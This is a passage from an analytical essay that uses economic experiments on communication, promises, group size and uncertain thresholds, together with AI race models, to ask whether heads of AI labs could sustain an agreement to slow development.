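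| Contact before choosing | Cooperated | Both cooperated | Confidence after meeting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 4% | 34 | 6 |
| Ten silent seconds | 24% | 8% | 37 | 2 |
| Two minutes, no promises | 43% | 22% | 55 | 16 |
| Two minutes, free talk | 77% | 68% | 70 | 37 |

Letting people talk but not make promises raised cooperation by 19 points, and letting them make promises added another 34. Seeing the partner's face in silence made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that people cooperate because the partner is no longer anonymous.

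He and colleagues attribute less than half of the 34 points to people's reluctance to break their word. At any given level of confidence in the partner, players in the first three versions cooperated at about the same rate. Players who could promise cooperated more often at the same level of confidence, which the researchers treat as the effect of commitment. They estimate that 62.4 per cent of the free talkers would have cooperated given their stated confidence alone. In fact 77 per cent did, so commitment accounts for about 15 points, or 26 per cent, of the total gain of 56 points. The researchers attribute the remaining 74 per cent to what they call type recognition, meaning that players became more confident after meeting and acted on that confidence. The published version of *The Sources of the Communication Gap* also ranks type recognition ahead of commitment and finds no effect of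 social distance.

A promise makes the speaker more reluctant to defect and gives the listener a reason to expect cooperation. The second effect may be larger, but this comparison is fragile because it assumes that expecting cooperation causes people to cooperate. Someone who has already decided to defect may claim to expect the worst of their partner as an excuse, and He and colleagues cannot rule that out.

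In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, players wrote promises knowing that some would never reach the other person. They tended to keep even the undelivered ones, but players who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that promises reveal trustworthiness more than they create it. Vanberg's experiment, which randomly switched players' partners, suggests that promises also create some trustworthiness. The evidence therefore supports both effects, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

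### How well can people spot a lie?

In the Dutch experiment, most of the information for type recognition came from whether players made a promise, rather than from their faces. Of the 74 players who could talk freely, 61 promised to cooperate, and 54 of those did. Only 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated. Of the 17 defectors, 10 had given themselves away by not promising, although they could have lied without penalty.

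The other 7 defectors did lie, and they fooled some people. In about one pair in five, one player cooperated and the other took the 12 euros. Players' accuracy score for judging their partners was 37, well above guessing but far from 100. Without promises to go on, the score fell to 16, which was only marginally significant. Players' confidence did not depend on a partner's sex, age or looks, none of which would have helped them much. Judgement was better in same-sex pairs (55) than in mixed pairs (20).

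In the 1977 experiment, where everyone in the pledging groups had to promise, players were very poor at predicting who would cooperate. Defectors guessed the overall rate of cooperation better than cooperators did, but were no better at picking out individuals. In two studies of television game shows, partners' choices were unrelated even though contestants talked freely before deciding.

These results suggest that people detect defectors mainly when defectors can stay silent and are reluctant to lie. If either condition is missing, listeners do little better than guessing.

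### What would follow for the heads of AI labs?

The players in these experiments were mostly students, so applying the results to the heads of the leading AI labs is inference. The lab heads know each other. Musk and Altman both helped found OpenAI, Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic, and Musk has since sued OpenAI. They also do much of their talking in public.

Powerful actors who have known one another for years have far better evidence about each other than two minutes in a laboratory could provide, but that helps only if the evidence is reassuring. The students in the Dutch experiment knew nothing about their partners at first, and conversation made them more optimistic on average. Rivals with a bad history may have settled opinions that another meeting does not change. If talking did not raise their confidence at all, they would lose the part of the gain in cooperation that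 comes from greater confidence, which the Dutch researchers put at three quarters.

Guilt about disappointing someone's expectations would also be weak between people who distrust each other. In the two-lab game, a promise can hold only if breaking it costs the lab more than 2 points. Suppose guilt would cost 4 points if the rival fully believed the promise, and proportionally less if the rival doubted it. Then the promise holds only if the lab's leader thinks the rival gave it better than even odds. A leader who thinks the rival never believed the promise would feel little guilt toward the rival about racing. The leader might still feel guilty toward employees and members of the public who did believe it, if the leader cares about them.

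A preference for keeping one's word is the most promising motive here because it does not depend on whether the other side believes the promise. But in Vanberg's experiment, it covered only promises that deciders had made themselves to their current partner. Deciders who were switched to a new partner disregarded promises that someone else had made to that partner. A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise is in the same position. A statement to the world at large may also bind its author less than a promise made directly to a rival.

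Public endorsements also reveal little about who intends to comply. When Amodei called for pacing and the other lab heads agreed within hours, agreeing required little of them and refusing would have looked bad. Their agreement resembles the required pledges of 1977, which every player made and which did not help identify the defectors. A private conversation about a specific limit on a specific training run would probably be more informative, because a leader who did not intend to comply could avoid committing, and the others would notice.

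## Does it help that there are only a few players?

A private conversation about a specific limit is easiest to arrange when few people have to take part. The September 2026 agreement on pacing came from the heads of just four companies. Economists have believed since Edward Chamberlin's work in 1929 that firms can keep prices high together more easily when there are fewer of them. Experiments partly support this, but in several of them the smallest groups gain the least from talking.

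### How numbers change the calculation

Suppose that *n* equal firms share a market worth 1 in every round. While they all keep to a high price, each gets 1/*n* per round. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If *w* is again the weight a firm puts on the next round, keeping the agreement is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 1. The agreement can therefore last only if *w* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, as Fonseca and Normann (2012) show in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*. This threshold is 0.50 for two firms, as in the two-lab game, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. It rises because each extra firm reduces the share a firm gets by keeping the agreement, while the gain from cheating stays the same.

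Trust also gets harder as the number of parties grows. If each party keeps its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.81 for two parties, 0.66 for four and 0.35 for ten. Independence is a strong assumption. If the same market pressure tempts everyone at once, promises tend to hold or fail together, and the chance that all of them hold is higher than these figures. But a single breach may also set off others. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, describe this as the "bad apple" hypothesis: many people cooperate only as long as the others do, so one person who never cooperates can undo a group, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

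The 1 − 1/*n* condition assumes that the members divide a prize of fixed size. In a public goods game, each contribution benefits everybody, so a larger group creates more total benefit and can make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose each dollar contributed returns 30 cents to every member. A free-rider saves 70 cents per dollar withheld, whatever the group's size, but loses 30 cents for every dollar that the others stop giving in response. If everyone follows a grim trigger, full contribution can last among four players when *w* is at least 0.78, and among ten players when *w* is at least 0.26.

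An AI race has features of both games. The labs divide the prize of market leadership, but they all benefit from a lower risk of disaster. So we can't tell from theory alone whether four labs are better placed than ten to sustain restraint.

### Groups that cannot talk

In a second 1988 paper, *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker compared groups of four with groups of ten. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, when each dollar in the pot returned 30 cents to every member, the groups of four gave 13 per cent of their money and the groups of ten gave 29 per cent. When it returned 75 cents, the groups of four gave 50 per cent and the groups of ten gave 46 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Isaac and Walker concluded that group size alone does not reduce contributions. Larger groups did worse when the return to each member shrank as the group grew, as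 happens when more people use a shared resource.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac et al., 1994) extended the comparison to groups of up to 100. At the 30-cent return, groups of four gave 18 per cent and groups of forty gave 44 per cent.

Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that these experiments had missed the advantage of very small groups, because the smallest groups had four players. They had students in Nottingham play ten rounds in groups of two, three, four or eight. With the 75-cent return, pairs gave 72 per cent on average, groups of three 55, groups of four 65 and groups of eight 49. All of them had given between 71 and 77 per cent in the first round, but cooperation decayed faster in the larger groups. With the 30-cent return the pattern reversed, and groups of eight gave 23 per cent against 11 per cent for groups of four. The experimenters think that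 larger groups reduce cooperation where it starts high and has far to fall, and increase it where it starts low. The meta-analysis *Institutions and Cooperation* likewise found inconsistent support for an effect of group size.

Market experiments give clearer evidence, and it is less encouraging for groups of four. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), two to five firms chose how much to produce, with higher total output lowering the price for all. Pairs managed some restraint. Three firms tended to produce what theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and markets with four or five firms were never collusive. More time doesn't seem to help groups of four. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran the game for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently.

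Four labs that only watch one another's releases are in roughly this position. On this evidence, it is no surprise that they race.

### Where talking adds the most

Fonseca and Normann tested how the gain from talking varies with the number of firms. They put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each round, every firm named a price between 0 and 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers. The groups played 29 rounds in silence, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each decision. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran a similar comparison in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, using a game where firms choose quantities, with some groups chatting and others silent throughout. The table gives total market profit as a percentage of the highest possible.

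| Firms | Price game, silent | Price game, talking | Quantity game, silent | Quantity game, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 63.1 | 97.4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 40.2 | 93.6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | not run | not run |

Small groups did better in every column, whether or not they could talk. But groups of two gained the least from talking in both games. In the price game, talking added 43 points for two firms, 75 for four, 63 for six and 54 for eight. In the quantity game, it added 7 points for two firms, 34 for four and 53 for six.

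The two findings fit together because the gain from talking depends on how much a group achieves without it. Two firms in the price game could get half of the possible profit without talking. Each knew exactly who had cut the price and could respond in the next round, so prices partly substituted for conversation. Four silent firms got almost nothing, so they had nearly all of the possible profit left to gain from talking. In the quantity game, a pair had even less to gain, since two firms that don't try to cooperate already earn 89 per cent of the maximum.

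This also helps explain Balliet's finding that talk raises cooperation more in larger groups, though Fonseca and colleagues note that Balliet had too few large groups to test this thoroughly.

In the price game, talking was less effective in larger groups. A firm that charges 99 when the rest charge 100 takes all the sales, so one cheat ruins the round for the others. Once all the firms charged 100, they kept doing so for an average of 16 rounds in groups of four and 10.8 in pairs, but only 4.3 in groups of six and 3.6 in groups of eight. Larger groups also recovered less often. After a round in which the price had fallen below 99, pairs returned to 100 in the next round 19 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for groups of four and 1 per cent for groups of eight. In the quantity game, a cheat takes only part of the others' profit, and six talking firms still came close to the maximum.

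Which game is closer to the AI race depends on how much the leader takes. If the first lab to build a very powerful system wins nearly everything, the race is closer to the price game. If labs a few months apart can all sell their models, it is closer to the quantity game. Groups of four that could talk did well in both games. Fonseca and Normann also ran six groups of four firms in the reverse order, with chat first and silence afterwards. These groups kept an average price of 67 after the chat closed, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked.

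This result is more relevant to the labs than the general belief that small numbers help, because it compares groups of about the right size that could and couldn't talk. But the students saw every price after every round, and nobody outside the group could sell to their customers.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Talking also reveals information, which can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

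A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would win one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it, and it takes less care.

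If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, which is full safety. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

If all the teams know all the capabilities, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up, which trails by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just over Δ lower, which gives it about *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster to deter the runner-up from overtaking.

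The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated with their formulas, in a race with *e* = 1 and µ = 4. In such a race, differences in capability can be up to four times as large as the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

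The risk rises with the number of teams in every column and with the teams' knowledge in every row. For four teams, learning one another's capabilities nearly doubles the risk. For ten teams, it adds little because the risk is already so high.

Neither pattern holds everywhere in the model. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. When enmity and µ are both low, shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

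### Can a conversation about capabilities do harm?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption for a race between two states. It adds a number *m*, called decisiveness, that sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

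Shared knowledge then leads rivals who discover that they are far apart to compete less, but leads rivals who discover that they are close to cut corners to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it.

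Their advice therefore depends on how decisive a race is, which nobody can measure directly. They suggest that states believe a race is highly decisive when they are confident about how effort turns into progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could be built, and secrecy and spending rose together. Lab leaders who expect to reach their goal within a few years, and who think they know how, are in a situation more like that of 1942 than 1939.

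Statements that nobody can check may be worse than silence or proof. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give up. The Americans believed that they were behind but could not tell by how much, and they raced to catch up. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI lab that boasts about an unreleased model could have the same effect on its rivals.

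Conversation can also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust for that reason. By their formulas, the four teams in the table face a 20 per cent risk of disaster when each knows only its own capability. If they meet, reveal their capabilities and halve their enmity, the risk is 22 per cent. If they halve their enmity without revealing their capabilities, it is 3 per cent. These figures depend on the model's accuracy, but they show that a friendly meeting can leave a race no safer if it also reveals how close the teams are in capability.

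This seems to contradict the earlier result that hidden progress undermines restraint. But the teams in the race models choose their safety level once and have no agreement to protect, so knowledge can only tempt or discourage them. Labs with an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping to it, but not how good the others' best unreleased model is. Talks that cover the limit on a training run and leave out test scores would avoid much of the harm, if someone trustworthy can confirm that labs are keeping to the limit without passing on the scores.

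### Rivals outside the room

All of these games have a fixed set of players, but new companies keep entering the AI race, such as Thinking Machines, which opened in 2025. The race also includes more than the four companies whose heads endorsed pacing in September. Meta develops advanced models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that anyone can run and modify them. Experts at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, already considered China when they assessed the lab leaders' commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published on 14 September.

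The quantity game illustrates how outsiders affect an agreement. Suppose four firms cooperate perfectly, and any other firm chooses the output that earns it the most. The table shows each firm's profit per round.

| Outsiders | Each of the four, without an agreement | Each of the four, with an agreement | Each outsider, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 613 | none |
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 1,089 |
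| 2 | 200 | 153 | 613 |

One outsider wipes out the four's whole gain from cutting back, because it expands as they cut. It ends up earning four times as much as any of them. With two outsiders, the four would do better to compete. With one outsider, total output still falls by a fifth, from 82.5 to 66. If output stands for the speed of AI development, the four labs would have made the world a little safer at no profit to themselves, and given the outsider a strong reason to stay outside.

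The calculation treats all the firms as equally strong, and outsiders who are far behind matter less. But an agreement among the leaders to slow down narrows the gap. An outsider that is six months behind and keeps up its pace while the leaders move at half speed draws level after a year. Outsiders that learn from the leaders' models and publications would also slow down somewhat, which would give the agreement more time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A slowdown by the leader could help it catch up.

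An outsider may also cause a disaster without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, both sides are less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. In their model, when neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, safety falls by up to 45 per cent if the loser's conduct matters as much as the winner's. Openly published models add to this problem. A company can promise to stop publishing weights, but it cannot recall those it has already released, and its promise does not bind the people who build on them.

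Inviting everyone to the talks would make an agreement harder to sustain. Ten parties need more patience than four to hold a price agreement together, and they are less likely to all keep their word. Stronger arrangements also become harder to set up. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, studied groups that could create their own institutions, such as penalties or enforced commitments to cooperate. These almost never formed once the group grew from four members to eight or twelve. Small talks are therefore easier to hold but leave out rivals who can undo them, while including those rivals makes a binding agreement less likely.

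One way around this is to offer outsiders something other than a place in the group. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Both sides can sometimes prefer to keep such a pact without anyone compelling them. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes, and the leader changes that gap by slowing down.

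## Does talk still work when the stakes are very high and the danger is uncertain?

Even if the right companies took part, talks about slowing down would have far higher stakes than any of the experiments so far. Students and villagers rarely played for more than a day's wage, and groups that failed to cooperate only earned less. Lab leaders would have to give up billions to avoid a disaster whose size and timing nobody knows. The best evidence on large sums comes from television, and the evidence on uncertain danger comes mostly from research on climate negotiations.

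### Large sums on television

Each episode of *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ran from 2007 to 2009, ended with two contestants and a jackpot. They talked for about 20 seconds, promising whatever they liked, and then each secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that contestant took everything. If both stole, neither got anything.

In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler analysed 574 contestants in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the median was £4,300, at a time when the median British worker earned £397 a week. The largest jackpot was £100,150, and one contestant stole all of it.

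Overall, 52.8 per cent of contestants split, close to the cooperation rate in laboratory experiments for small sums. Both contestants split in 31 per cent of the episodes and both stole in 25 per cent. In the remaining 44 per cent, one contestant took everything.

For jackpots of up to £500, 73 per cent of contestants split. The rate fell to about 45 per cent as the sums grew and then levelled off, with no detectable decline above £1,500. On the American show *Friend or Foe*, almost half the contestants cooperated whether they played for $200 or more than $10,000, according to *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003). Large prizes therefore seem to reduce cooperation somewhat without eliminating it. The evidence covers prizes only up to about £100,000, so any claim about billions is a guess.

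People also judge how large a sum is by what they compare it with. A few hundred pounds would be an enormous stake in a laboratory, but contestants who had hoped for tens of thousands seem to have seen it as "peanuts" and split it. In the early episodes, before contestants had seen on television what a normal jackpot was, doubling the most they could have won raised their chance of splitting the actual jackpot by more than 12 percentage points.

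*Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* found something similar with tiny sums. In a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 yen, 151 people did not cooperate at all. When the same people played several games with different stakes at once, their cooperation rate was 71.5 per cent in the smallest game and 24.5 per cent in the largest. If lab leaders are like this, they will readily cooperate where the sacrifice seems small compared with winning the race, such as by sharing safety research. That cooperation would be weak evidence that they would also give up a lead.

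### What the contestants' promises were worth

All the pairs on *Golden Balls* talked, so we can't use the show to measure directly how much talking adds. The closest thing to a comparison is in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012), which studied 286 of the contestants. The producers had interviewed contestants in private before the game, and 148 of them had said clearly what they would do in the final: 68 planned to split and 80 to steal. About three in ten changed their minds, but in both directions, and in the end 70 split.

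The whole show, including the final conversation, left the number of cooperators almost unchanged. This effect is much weaker than the laboratory experiments would suggest. But the interviews took place before anyone knew the size of the jackpot or who the other finalist would be, so a bigger prize may have cancelled out a benefit from talking.

Van den Assem and colleagues found that 53 per cent of contestants explicitly promised in conversation to split the jackpot, and that a typical contestant who promised was 31 percentage points more likely to do so. No other characteristic predicted cooperation as well. They do not claim that promising caused the cooperation, and their regressions do not show whether promises were less reliable when the jackpot was larger.

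Contestants' wording also mattered. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classified their statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I came here to split" only implies a promise, and "I'll split if you do" depends on the other person. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate. The paper proposes that defectors dislike outright lies, so they choose words that they can later defend as true.

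This is awkward for AI labs, because nearly every serious offer to slow down is conditional. The condition is reasonable, but a lab that intends to race can always use it as an excuse by claiming that a rival broke the deal first. A condition is harder to exploit if it names something outsiders can check, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

Contestants made poor use of the information in promises. They were no more likely to split when their opponent had promised to, and if anything were slightly less likely. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) showed people clips of the final conversations and asked them to predict the choices. Viewers were right only 54 per cent of the time, and those who watched without sound did no better than chance. Telling viewers the right answer after each clip did not help. A simple machine-learning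 model that used facial expressions, voices and words was right about 66 per cent of the time on conversations not used to train it. In the same footage, contestants who made explicit, unconditional promises were 43 per cent less likely to steal than the others.

### How a studio differs from an AI race

The finalists played once and had met only that day, so they had no ongoing relationship to protect. But millions of people were watching, which may have made some contestants reluctant to look greedy and others reluctant to look naive. The public also watches AI labs, but it can't see a secret training run the way viewers could see a contestant open a ball marked "steal".

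Cooperating also carries less risk on the show than in an AI race. A contestant who expected the other to steal would leave with nothing either way, so they lost no money by splitting and looked generous. But a lab that holds back while its rival races loses ground. The show's cooperation rate is therefore probably higher than it would be with the payoffs of an AI race.

Past hostility may make rivals less likely to cooperate. Earlier in each episode, contestants voted to throw one another out. Those whose final opponent had voted against them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split, although only 28 contestants were in that position. Earlier lies made no difference in van den Assem and colleagues' data, perhaps because contestants saw bluffing as part of the game. If this carries over to AI races, a lab leader may overlook a rival's boasts about its models more easily than an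 attempt to force the lab out of business.

### When a known danger enforces the promise

In most of the games so far, every extra bit of cooperation did a little good. Some dangers instead have a threshold, beyond which everybody suffers a large loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this kind of danger in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using a game played by 400 students in groups of ten.

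Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15 of their starting €31. Before buying, each student typed a proposed group target and a pledge of how many chips they would buy. The pledges were not binding, and the students played only once.

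If the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth does best to do the same. Those chips cost the student €6 and return 75 cents, for a net cost of €5.25, while buying none would leave the group short of 150 chips and cost the student €15. But if nobody else buys any chips, one student cannot reach 150 alone and does best to buy none. This makes the game a stag hunt. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a theoretical paper by Barrett, states that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

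The groups reached the threshold in 18 of 20 games. The loss was exactly €15 in half of the games and could be anything from €10 to €20 in the other half, but this uncertainty made no significant difference. In both versions, 98 per cent of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Both failures happened because one student bought far fewer than promised.

At Brown University, exchanging typed numbers did not raise cooperation on average. Here communication was just as limited, but students coordinated almost perfectly because those who expected the others to keep their pledges had no reason to break their own. Every group could exchange pledges, though, so the experiment does not show how groups would have done without communicating. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that cooperation is likely in such coordination games, especially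 when players can communicate and observe one another.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In another 20 groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after the students had decided. The average threshold was still 150. The loss was certain in 16 of these groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four. Groups bought 77 to 80 chips on average, about half as many as when the threshold was known, but students pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each instead of 15. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from questionnaire answers that the students were using pledges to get others to contribute.

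The uncertainty turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each of the ten students, and the chip also pays each of them 5 cents. The buyer therefore gets 20 cents from a chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but no individual has a reason to buy the expensive ones.

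*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) later compared five degrees of uncertainty, with ten groups in each. Its results for a known threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups. The second column of the table shows what one more €1 chip is worth to the student who buys it. For the known threshold, this assumes that the chip brings the total to 150.

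| Threshold, in chips | Value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where a chip was worth less to its buyer than its price. Better information about the threshold helped little until it was very precise. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 made students more honest, but the groups still fell short every time. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

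In the model, the students can sustain cooperation only if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which here is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The number of players does not affect this limit, so a group of four labs would not escape the problem just by being small. A larger loss would raise the limit. If each student stood to lose €150, the game would still be a stag hunt even with a range from 100 to 200 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, but the formula implies that uncertainty is less destructive when people believe the possible loss is huge compared with the cost of preventing it.

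### Does AI have a known threshold?

Applying the chip experiment to AI is an inference. A lab's chips would be months of delay and money spent on safety, and the threshold would be the amount of caution that prevents a disaster. Nobody knows that amount. The students knew the odds, but nobody knows them for AI. In other threshold experiments, uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the odds, a condition economists call ambiguity.

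The heads of the labs also disagree about how near the danger is and how much the world would lose. In the 2012 experiment, disagreement about the loss appeared harmless, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 cost of contributing. A leader who thinks the expected loss is smaller than what they would give up by waiting is not in a stag hunt, and learning that the others will hold back would only make racing more attractive. Disagreement about when the danger begins does harm even if everyone agrees that the loss would be terrible, because each leader can believe one more model will be safe.

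The labs could agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of computation for a training run. Governments did something like this in 2009, when the Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping global warming below 2 degrees Celsius. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the countries then pledged too little to meet it. An agreed limit solves part of the problem, because everybody knows where it is and can say whether they will respect it. But a lab that exceeds the limit by 5 per cent does not set off a disaster by doing so. The threat of disaster made the students' promises credible, so the labs or their governments would have to supply another penalty.

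### When one lab has more to lose

The students all had the same money and prospects, but labs differ in both, so a danger great enough to restrain one lab may not restrain another. In the two-lab game, where each lab earned 3 from joint restraint and 5 from racing alone, an expected loss of more than 2 was enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If the leading lab would earn 7 by racing alone, because it is closer to dominating the market, it would have to expect a loss of more than 4 before it preferred joint restraint.

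If the expected loss is 3.5, the two labs have different incentives. Joint restraint gives each lab 3. The follower would get only 1.5 by racing alone, so it holds back if it trusts the leader. The leader would get 3.5 by racing alone, so it races even if it trusts the follower. More conversation about the danger would not help unless it changed the leader's estimate of the loss, but a concession from the follower might. If the follower gave up one point to the leader, joint restraint would be worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the follower, and both would prefer it to racing alone. The concession could be a slowdown that leaves the leader's margin intact.

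The experiments offer some support for bargaining over shares. Groups facing an uncertain threshold coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden equitably. Powerful parties can also move first. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, mention that the joint announcement of emissions cuts by the United States and China is commonly read as an attempt to spur less motivated countries.

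In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, weaker teams can take more risk than the leader. Which lab is hardest to hold back depends on whether stopping would make the leader lose its position or the laggards lose their last chance to catch up.

### The temptation of a last round

Every contestant on *Golden Balls* was playing a last round, with far more money at stake than the Brown students had in theirs. A lab that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead is in a similar position, because the prize is very large and its rivals may not be able to respond afterwards.

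Suppose that two labs put a weight of 0.9 on the next round, if there is one, and that the contest has a chance *q* of ending in each round. The effective weight on the future is then 0.9 × (1 − *q*). The two-lab game needs a weight of at least 0.5, so restraint can survive until *q* reaches about 44 per cent. But a decisive lead also makes racing alone more profitable. If the lone racer earns 10 instead of 5, the weight needed rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or 0.78, and restraint breaks down once *q* is above about 14 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that restraint can fail even when the labs are not sure that the end is near.

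A bigger prize for defecting also sharpens the conflict between the players. The index *K*, which is low when interests conflict sharply, falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in this example. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) combined 212 estimates of the correlation between people's trust in others and their own cooperation. The correlation was stronger when interests conflicted more, and was the same in one-shot and repeated games. They argue that people with little to gain from cheating may cooperate for other reasons, whereas people who are strongly tempted want to know whether the other side means well.

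Most of this evidence is correlational, so distrust may again be an excuse for defecting rather than the cause. The link was also weaker between groups than between individuals, and labs are groups. Still, the evidence fits Jin and colleagues' finding that talk helps more when interests conflict more sharply. If conversation builds trust, it may help most when the race becomes decisive. But the game-show contestants suggest that people under such temptation may not respond to a promise even when it is a good guide to what the other person will do.

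Fear could offset the temptation to race if the decisive model is also the most dangerous one. With a prize of 10 for racing alone, the leader would hold back only if it expected a loss of more than 7, compared with more than 2 in the original game. Uncertainty makes it harder to keep expecting a loss that large, and a leader who is about to win has a strong motive to doubt the danger. Labs are therefore more likely to reach a lasting bargain if they talk while none of them expects its next model to decide the race.

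## How long did competing firms keep agreements they reached by talking?

Experiments end after an hour or two, but an agreement among AI labs would have to hold for months or years. The closest commercial precedent is the cartel, a group of competing firms that agree to fix prices, limit output or share out customers. Cartels usually have few members, who meet repeatedly. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce the deal. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that this temptation makes cartels fundamentally unstable. Economists have since collected enough records of real cartels to test his claim.

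### How long cartels last

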